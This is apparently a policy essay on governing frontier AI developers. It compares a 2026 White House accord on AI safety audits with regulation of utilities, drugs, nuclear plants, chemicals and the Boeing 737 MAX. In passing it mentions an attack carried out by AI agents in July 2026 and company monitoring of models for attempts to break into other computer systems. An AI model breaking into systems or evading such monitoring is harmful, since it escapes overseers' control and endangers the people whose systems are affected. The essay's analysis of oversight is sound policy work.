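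The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI came first with 83 per cent. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to copy it. The average there was 17 per cent, mostly because 11 of the 16 companies disclosed nothing relevant and scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

A company might have scored zero because its security was poor or because it kept good security secret. It could also have scored high for describing a practice that its staff often ignored. The study is therefore better evidence about whether outsiders can check companies' promises than about whether companies keep them. It also provides little evidence about whether promises hold under pressure, since it did not follow a burdensome commitment through a period when the company would have benefited from breaking it.

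The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, covers a wider range of behaviour in its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public information and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI that might surpass humans. The grades combine promises with practices, depend on the experts' judgement, and predate the reversals and pauses of 2026. They still suggest that companies differ widely, so a reform that works at the most careful developer may not spread to the rest.

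### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of promises that the federal government had asked the six companies to make. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to enter other computer systems. An internal team, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator, would check that this monitoring worked. A committee of independent directors would receive the reports and make sure staff fixed any problems.

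The Accord's design resembles that of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on companies' financial controls, but the Accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) presents the Accord as a move away from June's voluntary federal review, in which officials would have examined the models.

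On 3 December, administration officials met the companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do | What outsiders would still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Whether the auditor is independent and sees enough |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing internal controls | Whether staff follow it |
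| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the standards are demanding enough |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Whether the committee meets, and what changes afterwards |

The dates improve on the original Accord because anyone can notice a missed deadline. But most of them only require a company to have a team, an auditor or a document in place. A company could meet all of them without delaying a model or changing a decision.

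Under the timetable, companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Auditors could use that month to help companies write better standards, or they could end up checking companies against rules designed to be easy to meet. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop common practices. For now, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, there is no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both pass their audits after very different examinations.

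It is also undecided who would check the auditors. The Super Intelligence Force has considered verifying companies' claims, but the government's testing centre has few staff and no power over releases. The companies choose the auditors, who report to the companies' own boards. If an auditor finds in February that a developer's controls don't work and the board committee decides to launch a model anyway, the Accord gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the launch.

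## Has building the regulator first worked in other industries?

In the 1980s and 1990s many governments sold their telephone and electricity companies to private investors. The new owners often had a monopoly, so somebody had to stop them from overcharging or neglecting customers. Some governments set up a regulator before the sale, some afterwards, and some not at all. Economists' comparisons of the results are the most direct evidence available on whether building the regulator first helps.

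After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, many Western advisers recommended selling state firms quickly, assuming that market institutions would develop once the firms had private owners. Some also hoped that a fast sale would make it harder for communists to return to power. Critics wanted courts, competition and regulators in place first, even if that delayed the sales.

### Why would a regulator attract investors?

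*Does sequencing matter?* (Wallsten, 2002) used data on 197 countries from 1985 to 1999 to compare those that created a separate telephone regulator before privatising the main operator with those that did not. The countries that started with a regulator had more investment in telecommunications and more fixed and mobile phones per person. Investors also paid more for their telephone companies.

Investors would pay more for a company with a regulator if the regulator made the investment less risky. A telephone company spends heavily on cables that it can't move to another country. Once the cables are in the ground, a government could force prices down and leave the owner with a loss. An investor who doesn't know what the rules will be wants a higher return to make up for this risk. Wallsten thinks a regulator with known rules reduces that extra return.

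Suppose a company will earn $100 million a year indefinitely. Investors who want a return of 10 per cent will pay $1 billion for it. If unclear rules make them want 15 per cent, they will pay only about $667 million. The same uncertainty can stop the company from growing, since a new line with an expected return of 12 per cent is worth building if investors want 10 per cent but not if they want 15.

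This explanation may also apply to AI. After the US government abruptly forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, investors could reasonably worry that it would happen again. A competent regulator with a settled procedure might reassure them. But they would then probably invest more in AI development, which someone who wants developers to slow down would consider a drawback.

### How large was the effect in electricity?

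Zhang, Parker and Kirkpatrick (2004), in *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries*, a working paper for an article published in 2005, studied 25 developing countries from 1985 to 2001. They asked whether a country produced more electricity after privatisation if it already had a regulator. Their model was, in simplified form:

ln(y) = b₁R + b₂P + b₃S + other factors

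Here y is electricity generated per person. R changes from 0 to 1 when the country sets up a regulator, and P changes from 0 to 1 when the country privatises some of its power generation. S changes to 1 at privatisation only if the regulator came first, so b₃ measures the extra difference associated with that order. The other factors include income, urbanisation, industry and an index of economic freedom.

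The estimate of b₃ was 0.062, which means about 6.4 per cent more electricity per person. In the same model, a country's income per person would have to rise by roughly 11 per cent to produce the same increase. The true increase in electricity per person could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test for countries that opened the market to competition before privatising. Converting their estimates to percentages gives these differences:

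| Outcome | Regulator before privatisation | Competition before privatisation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Electricity generated per person | 6.4% higher | 6.0% higher |
| Generating capacity per person | 4.5% higher | 4.7% higher |
| Electricity per unit of capacity | 4.1% higher, not statistically significant | 5.0% higher |
| Electricity per employee | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The results for employees are unreliable because some countries' figures included water workers. Neither a regulator nor privatisation had a clear effect by itself. If the estimates are right, a government would have gained little from building a regulator or selling its power stations without doing the other.

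### Would these countries have done better anyway?

The main weakness of these studies is that governments chose the order themselves. A government with a failing telephone company might sell it as quickly as possible, while one with a healthier company could take the time to set up a regulator first. The second country would probably have better telephone service ten years later even if the regulator had done nothing. Wallsten acknowledges this selection problem, as do Zhang and colleagues.

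Zhang and colleagues deal with part of the problem by comparing each country with its own past. This removes the effect of anything permanent, such as geography, but not the effect of changes that happen together. A new government might create a regulator, reform the courts and reduce inflation in the same few years, and the regulator's estimated effect could then include the benefits of the other two changes.

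According to the reform dates in the study, only eight countries set up a regulator in an earlier year than they privatised, and seven of those were in Latin America. Nicaragua and South Africa didn't privatise until 2001, the last year of the data, so the result depends mostly on Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru. It could partly reflect something else that these neighbours had in common.

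Before privatising electricity, Bolivia, Chile, Colombia and Peru all opened their markets to competition as well as setting up a regulator. Zhang and colleagues tested the two reforms in separate models, so their estimate for the regulator may include some of the effect of competition. Their later paper, *Electricity Sector Reform in Developing Countries* (2008), makes this more likely. Across 36 countries up to 2003, they found that competition improved performance, whereas regulation and privatisation brought no obvious gains on their own, although some combinations of reforms helped. Wallsten's *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation in Telecommunications Markets* (1999) had also found competition to be the most successful reform in 30 African and Latin American countries.

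Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, tried to solve the selection problem with a different method. They studied 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa from 1995 to 2010. They predicted each country's reforms from its level of democracy, legal tradition, natural resource income and year of independence, then estimated how much the predicted reforms affected telephone service. The method works only if these factors affect telephone service solely through the reforms. This is hard to believe for natural resource income, because an oil-rich state can pay for a telephone network without reforming anything.

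A study of telecoms privatisation found that setting up a regulator first led to more fixed lines but also to higher prices. Waiting lists became shorter, but lines developed more faults and companies took longer to repair them. Before statistical adjustment, countries that set up the regulator first had fewer fixed lines (11.3 per 100 people, compared with 13.1 elsewhere), so the reported increase in lines depends heavily on the method.

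Setting up the telecoms regulator before allowing competition was associated with fewer fixed lines, lower productivity and higher fixed-line prices, with no difference in mobile access or prices. Cambini and colleagues blame regulatory capture by the old monopoly, though they did not measure capture directly. They point out that a regulator without enough money or technical expertise may have to rely on information from the companies it oversees. A regulator set up early may end up protecting those companies from newcomers if it can't check what they tell it.

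### Did these governments build capacity or just create an agency?

Zhang and colleagues counted a country as having a regulator if it claimed to have an electricity agency that no ministry directly controlled. They had too little information to measure what each agency could do, so an agency with a few clerks counted the same as one with a hundred engineers.

The studies are weaker evidence for building regulatory capacity than they first appear. They test whether it helps to create a separate agency early, which a legislature can do quickly. The argument that AI regulators need lead time is about hiring and training experts, which is slower. None of the studies measures how long that work took or how much of it a country had finished before privatising.

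Zhang and colleagues describe an older study that comes closer to measuring capacity, comparing telephone companies in seven developing countries before and after privatisation. Performance improved more in countries whose regulation gave companies good incentives, provided the regulator with information and committed the government to keeping its word. Seven countries are too few to establish much, but the comparison suggests that funders should consider what an agency can do at least as carefully as when it opens.

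A World Bank note on utility regulation recommends setting up the agency well before privatisation, with competent staff, its own finances and the means to enforce its decisions. For countries with few skilled people, it also recommends having the agency make fewer decisions and contract out some of its work. An AI regulator short of engineers could follow the same advice by starting with duties that need little judgement, such as checking whether a developer has reported an incident on time.

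More investment and electricity are also weak evidence about safety. A telephone regulator succeeds if people get a working line at a fair price, and it can count the lines. An AI regulator would be trying to prevent accidents that may never have happened before. An agency that had to keep dangerous products away from the public is a better test of whether early expertise helps a government prevent harm.

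### How did the Food and Drug Administration get its powers?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now decides whether a company may sell a new medicine. It began as a group of government chemists with no such power. Congress gave the agency its authority over medicines mainly through laws passed in 1906, 1938 and 1962.

Before 1906, chemists at the Department of Agriculture could analyse foods and medicines but rarely act against their sellers. The chemists' leader, Harvey Wiley, ran experiments in which volunteers ate food containing borax and other preservatives. He campaigned for a national law for years without success. Then journalists exposed worthless and addictive patent medicines, and Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public with its account of Chicago's meatpacking plants. Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906.

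The act suited an agency of chemists because it banned adulterated and mislabelled products, which a chemist could often detect by comparing a bottle's contents with its label. But a company could still sell a new medicine without testing it or getting approval. In 1911, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover false promises of a cure. Congress banned such promises the following year, but only when officials could prove that the seller meant to deceive.

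By 1933 officials knew the gaps in the law well. They helped draft a stronger bill and assembled an exhibition of harmful products they had no power to remove from sale. Congress argued over the bill for five years.

In 1937 a Tennessee company began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for treating infections. Its chemist had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and the company had not tested the mixture for safety. The product killed many people, including many children. FDA inspectors traced the remaining bottles across the country, but they could legally seize them only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the company had called it a solution, the inspectors would have had no legal basis for taking it.

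The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. Earlier versions of the bill did not include this requirement. The Elixir Sulfanilamide disaster of 1937 had revealed a specific gap in the law, and the FDA already understood drugs well enough to explain how to fill it. But the new power was limited, because a company could start selling if the FDA did not object within a set period.

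The agency's best-known use of this power began in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, was a pharmacologist who as a student had worked on the research that identified the poison in the 1937 elixir. She thought the evidence of thalidomide's safety was inadequate. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the company had to submit more information and the waiting period started again. She had asked about nerve damage and safety in pregnancy before doctors abroad established in late 1961 that the drug caused severe birth defects.

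Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company had already given it to doctors for supposedly experimental use. The FDA had little control over such experiments, and some American babies were affected. When the story became widely known in 1962, a drug bill from Senate hearings on high prices was making little progress. Congress passed a revised version within months.

The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug worked, gave the FDA more control over experiments on patients and barred sales until the agency had actively approved the drug. The thalidomide crisis gave Congress a reason to pass the law, but the FDA's years of reviewing drugs helped determine what was in it. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, so the requirement to prove that drugs worked had little to do with it. FDA reviewers had learned that they couldn't judge whether a drug's risks were acceptable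 without knowing its benefits, and they were already considering both.

### Does this history favor capacity first or crisis first?

Wiley's chemists and the officials of 1933 had plenty of expertise but could not persuade Congress to act. If legislators act only after people have been harmed, a funder might do better to save its money until the public is paying attention. But someone has to know what to ask for then, and the FDA knew because it had been doing related work for decades.

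A comparison of 1937 and 1960 gives a stronger reason to build capacity early. The FDA had capable staff in both years, but in 1937 it could act only after a poisonous drug was on sale, and its inspectors had to collect the bottles. By 1960 it could demand evidence before a drug was sold, and a reviewer with the right training used that authority to block thalidomide, preventing a much larger disaster. Two cases can't prove that the law made the difference, and a less persistent reviewer might have approved the drug. Still, the FDA's expertise did much more good once the agency could act before a sale. The American and British AI testing bodies have even less power than the FDA had in 1937.

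The details of that authority matter too. Under OpenAI's plan for the American testing centre, as under the 1938 act, a missed deadline would let the product go on sale, but Kelsey could at least keep restarting the review period.

*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010), a history of the FDA's regulation of medicines, offers another explanation for the agency's power, arguing that it came mainly from the FDA's reputation, which also limited what the agency could do. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette that the public finds this reputation compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe and generally "gets it right". An agency can earn such trust only if people can see its work. When officials told the American AI testing centre to pause publishing its reports, they reduced its chance to build a reputation that might later have helped it gain authority.

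*The conquering bureaucracy*, Whittington's review of Carpenter's book, presents the same events less favorably, as a history of FDA regulators entrenching and extending their own power. Experts who help write a law may ask for powers that make their agency more important, and legislators may not examine the request closely after a disaster. This is one reason to publish proposals for AI laws before a crisis, when critics still have time to object.

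The FDA's history gives only limited support to building capacity first, because it is a single successful case. People remember the FDA partly because it became powerful. If a country had trained drug experts, suffered a disaster and still passed no useful law, its case would be less well known, and counting only the successes would overstate how often preparation leads to effective regulation.

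### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When a government sells a state telephone company to investors, the company becomes more interested in profit, so the government has an obvious reason to set up a regulator before the sale. Developer governance reform instead changes how a company makes decisions. Most frontier developers are already private, and the reform is supposed to restrain their pursuit of profit. Delaying privatisation protected telephone customers, but delaying governance reform until a regulator is ready would leave the developers as they are and give the public no such protection.

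Governments have also lost the chance to regulate AI before private companies take control of it. Their position is closer to that of a country that sold its telephone company years ago without first setting up a regulator and is now deciding what to do. Studies of privatisation mostly measure the effects of setting up the regulator first, so they provide little evidence on how best to recover from starting late.

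A drug maker tests a particular compound, submits the results and then sells the same compound. But an AI developer can alter a model or its safeguards after release, and customers can connect it to tools it was never tested with. If a regulator approved an AI model once, as the FDA approves a pill, it would have to decide which later changes required another review.

AI can also cause harm before its developer has a product to submit for review. A review that began with an application to sell would have come too late to stop the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The FDA faced a smaller version of this problem in 1962, when thalidomide had already reached patients through experiments. Congress responded by extending the agency's control to testing.

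If a review misses a danger in an AI model, it may be impossible to withdraw the model. FDA inspectors could find bottles of the elixir because each one was in a shop, a doctor's office or a home, but nobody could track down every copy of a model that the public has downloaded. The FDA also had 56 years between its first major law and the power to require proof that a drug worked, and two disasters during that time revealed what was missing.

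## Have industries that reformed themselves become safer?

Nuclear and chemical companies responded to public anger after disasters by agreeing to supervise themselves. American nuclear plants became more reliable and probably safer. Chemical companies that joined their industry's programme cut pollution no faster than companies outside it, and may have cut it more slowly.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

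In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Electricity companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and they still control it. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes an INPO board of 12 chief executives and 2 presidents, all from member companies.

INPO relies mainly on peer inspection. It sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators work and look for weaknesses in maintenance and training. The team compares the plant with the best practice in the industry, which may be well above the legal minimum. INPO then rates the plant and tells its chief executive the result. At private meetings, it has also shown chief executives how their plants rank against the others. A low ranking can embarrass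 even an executive with little technical knowledge. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank but prevents the public from checking its judgements.

Insurance gives the companies a financial reason to care about the safety of each other's plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of other reactors must contribute. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the NRC, argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise they were insuring each other. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but he says a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

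The NRC can also shut a plant down. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that INPO twice showed the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Companies therefore had a reason to fix problems while only their peers knew about them.

Peer pressure was sometimes too weak on its own. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before 1987, when the NRC learned that operators had slept on duty and closed the plant. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. The case suggests that INPO's opinion had more influence once the regulator had acted.

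### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

Over the two decades after Three Mile Island, American reactors had fewer unplanned shutdowns and spent more of the year producing electricity. Fewer unplanned shutdowns are a sign of better safety, because other equipment has to work to cool the reactor after each one. Rees gives the fullest account of this change in *Hostages of Each Other* and considers the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

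It is hard to know how much of the improvement INPO caused. Almost every operator joined at once, so researchers can't compare members with similar companies that stayed out. The NRC also tightened its requirements after the accident, and operators gained experience. Running a plant reliably became more profitable as some states opened their electricity markets to competition. In 2000, the NRC introduced a new oversight process to address weaknesses in the old one, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

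A plant can also run reliably while a danger goes unnoticed. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for years without INPO or the NRC catching it. INPO's record suggests that peer inspection can help a great deal, but it doesn't show that it could replace a regulator, because the industry has never operated without one.

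### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to improve its reputation on its own. In 1989, the main American trade association created Responsible Care and required all its members to take part. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed codes like this only in industries that the public or government distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

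Responsible Care covered more than 100 management practices, from emergency planning to handling waste, but it didn't specify how much companies had to achieve. A company could have met the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study.

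A programme like this can appeal most to the heaviest polluters. Suppose membership is worth $3 million a year to one of them, because campaigners and officials put less pressure on members. Dues and paperwork cost $1 million, and reducing pollution would cost another $5 million. If nobody checks, the company can join, change nothing and be $2 million better off. Membership may be worth only $500,000 to a cleaner company that attracts little criticism, so it has no financial reason to join.

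The polluter will do the real work only if:

K < q × L

where K is the cost of the work, q is the chance that somebody catches the company shirking, and L is what it would then lose. In this example K is $5 million, but a company that was expelled would lose only the $2 million it gains from membership. Even if the association caught every shirker, the polluter would rather leave than clean up. Expulsion would protect the programme's reputation without making this company any cleaner. A nuclear operator that might lose its insurance has far more at stake.

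### What happened to pollution?

King and Lenox, two business scholars, published their test of Responsible Care in 2000. They used government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a facility of a given size would normally emit in each part of the industry, and measured how far each facility was above or below that amount.

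Responsible Care members tended to be larger and better known than other companies, and to have dirtier plants than the norm for their part of the industry. This fits the theory that weak programmes attract polluters, but many of these companies already belonged to the trade association when it made Responsible Care compulsory. King and Lenox found little sign that companies joining later were dirtier than existing members. The programme may have protected polluters that already belonged more than it attracted new ones.

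Members also improved more slowly than non-members in King and Lenox's basic comparison. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies. That second test depended on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Neither test showed that Responsible Care had helped.

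Total emissions across the industry, weighted by toxicity, nevertheless fell by nearly half. An association that looked only at its own members could have seen cleaner plants and concluded that its programme worked. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017, but here too, readers can't tell what the programme contributed without knowing what happened at other companies.

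Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried harder to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joined. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether the firm would join. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. Since nothing else had changed in Louisiana, any change in that plant's pollution would be better evidence of the effect of membership. The method assumes that Dow doesn't also use what it learns in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

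They found that taking part in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants in the study was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to nearly four years of that decline. But an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and found no clear average effect on pollution per employee. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased pollution.

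Membership could increase pollution if companies treated it as a substitute for effort, or if regulators inspected members less closely. The draft suggests both explanations without testing them. It also notes that managers may have concentrated on preventing accidents, since the programme was a response to Bhopal. A plant could release more pollution in normal operation and still be less likely to explode.

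### Did outside certification fix the programme?

Responsible Care's defenders could reply that these studies describe an old version of the programme. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) said the earlier codes had been replaced by a new management system and a security programme that outsiders would verify. From 2005, every member had to have an outside body certify its management system.

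Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other chemical plants before and after this change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible average effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and also found no significant average effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so this study might have missed a modest improvement.

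These results give reason to doubt that audits alone will make AI companies safer. An auditor can confirm that a company has a process for finding dangers without showing that the process finds many. The consequences of a bad audit probably matter more than whether an audit takes place.

### Do companies keep their promises when regulators are watching?

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how regulators' behaviour affects whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. In the United States, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own environmental violations can receive a lower penalty, and some companies may promise to do so only for that reason. Short and Toffel used data from 1993 to 2003 on industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to test which circumstances made a facility more likely to follow its promise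 with better compliance.

Facilities were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and also when they had made the promises without an explicit threat of penalties.

These findings can both be true because watching a company is different from threatening it. Frequent inspections apply to everyone, so a manager who spends money on compliance knows that competitors will find it hard to cheat. A threat singles out one company, whose managers may promise whatever will make the threat go away and then lose interest. Short and Toffel think regulators can strengthen or weaken a company's own motivation to behave well. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten companies they already distrust, and those companies would have broken their promises anyway.

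Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation therefore worked least well at the facilities that most needed to improve, and Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

This research gives advocates of developer reform a reason to want more government inspectors, even if the inspectors rarely punish anybody. It also suggests that an AI company's reason for making a promise matters. Company leaders offered the promises to admit embedded evaluators, whereas the White House asked for the Accord after a summer in which it forced one developer's models offline. If AI companies behave like these facilities, the promises about evaluators may last longer. But both sets of promises lack the condition that helped most, because no federal agency watches frontier developers as closely as environmental officials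 watched some of the facilities.

### Would one AI accident hurt every developer?

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial checking among the features of effective programmes. Nuclear power companies also shared an interest in preventing accidents. They mostly served separate areas, so an operator in Georgia gained no customers when a Pennsylvania plant closed, but it could lose a great deal if an accident turned the public against nuclear power.

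AI developers compete directly, so one can profit from another's setbacks. When the government forced Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling theirs. A serious enough accident, however, might lead to restrictions on the whole industry.

Even a shared reputation may not be enough to make self-regulation work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company therefore has a reason to want a programme, but also to leave the work to others. The Bhopal disaster damaged the reputation of every chemical company, yet many still made little effort.

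A law could make AI developers share the cost of accidents, as the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators. Suppose there are five developers, and each must pay $2 billion if any of the others causes a catastrophe. If one careless company has a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year, each of the other four can expect to lose $20 million a year. Together they would have reason to spend up to $80 million a year making that company safer, which is close to the estimated budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. They would have less reason if they expected to win many of its customers after an accident.

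### What could a careless developer lose?

A developer that left the White House Accord today would probably face criticism and little else. Insurers don't have the hold over AI companies that they have over nuclear plants. Large customers could provide some of the missing pressure. If banks and government departments bought AI services only from members in good standing, expulsion would cost a developer money. For this to work, customers would have to follow the rule even when an expelled company had the best model.

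Competition law may also prevent developers from punishing each other. King and Lenox note that it often limits the penalties a trade association can impose. Winter and Bullock want governments to let developers exchange safety information, but that permission would not necessarily let several developers act together against a rival. An independent body or a regulator may have to impose the penalty.

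The small number of frontier developers should make cooperation easier. In a small group, a company is less able to assume that its own effort makes little difference, and it may value the industry's reputation enough to do more than its share. But the most careful developers can't make commitments for the rest, and the Future of Life Institute's grades suggest that safety practices differ widely across the industry. If Short and Toffel's finding applies to AI, the developers with the worst records would be the least likely to honour a common code.

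New companies can also stay outside an industry safety programme. INPO faces this problem even in an industry with strict licensing. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, Place says INPO has had little communication with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors. An AI programme would have to persuade new developers in several countries to join, and some of these developers may see no advantage in adopting standards that established companies wrote.

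### Who would inspect AI companies, and whom would they tell?

INPO can borrow inspectors from other plants because nuclear operators have relatively few secrets to protect from each other. An engineer from one AI developer who inspected another could learn how to build a better model. Embedded evaluators who work for no developer avoid much of this problem, but they would still need an agreed standard. Nuclear operators broadly agree on what a well-run reactor looks like, whereas AI developers disagree about how likely the worst dangers are and whether it is safe to let the public download powerful models.

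Researchers would also find it hard to tell whether an AI safety programme was working. They could expose Responsible Care's weaknesses because American law had required factories to report toxic emissions since 1987, whether or not they belonged to the programme. King and Lenox warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. A comparable register of AI incidents would need a legal duty to report and a small staff to check the entries. The public could use it to compare developers that join a safety programme with those that don't.

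The nuclear industry also had a government regulator before it began regulating itself. The NRC opened in 1975, four years before INPO, and already had the power to close plants. The chemical industry had a regulator too, the Environmental Protection Agency, but Responsible Care's codes went beyond the law and the agency didn't enforce them. A government regulator seems to help self-regulation most when the industry's inspectors can report bad results to it and expect it to act.

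An evaluator in Europe who found a serious danger could take the evidence to the EU's AI Office. The US testing centre couldn't act on such evidence, and the Commerce Department's June order was so broad and abrupt that evaluators might hesitate to report a problem they thought the company could fix.

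## What happens when a regulator relies on firms it cannot check?

A regulator may have the power to stop a company but depend on that company to know when to use it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. American regulators of offshore drilling and investment banking also relied heavily on the companies they oversaw before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the financial crisis in 2008. A regulator of frontier AI developers would probably have to rely on them in similar ways.

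### Why did Boeing employees work for the FAA?

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of an airliner, so American law lets it delegate some of the work. At Boeing, employees called authorised representatives confirm on the FAA's behalf that a design meets its rules. Under an older system, the FAA appointed people in this role individually, and they reported to it. By the time of the 737 MAX, the FAA authorised Boeing as an organisation, and Boeing chose and managed the representatives.

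Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's A320neo and wanted airlines to adopt the 737 MAX without having to train their pilots in a simulator. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a countdown clock in the senior managers' conference room.

The plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push a plane that was flying normally towards the ground.

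The FAA could have examined MCAS closely, but Boeing gave it little reason to. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed, and the committee has no evidence that this person told the FAA.

Some representatives also knew of specific dangers. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2015 another representative asked whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

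In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more control over the plane at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

A Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines crash killed 157 in March 2019. In both, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

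Boeing's representatives had to protect the FAA's interests while Boeing controlled their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee notes that some of the representatives' silence did not break FAA rules, so stricter enforcement of those rules would have missed it.

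### What did the FAA do wrong?

Two months after the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, aviation authorities from several countries began examining how the agency had approved MCAS. Their report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they knew too little about MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) explains that the agency's limited involvement also kept it from properly assessing how Boeing proposed to certify the system. The FAA had delegated work on MCAS without understanding the system well enough to judge whether delegating it was safe.

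But the FAA's problems went beyond a shortage of experts. Several of its career officials documented cases in which managers had overruled the agency's specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on another plane, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as a reason colleagues didn't report them.

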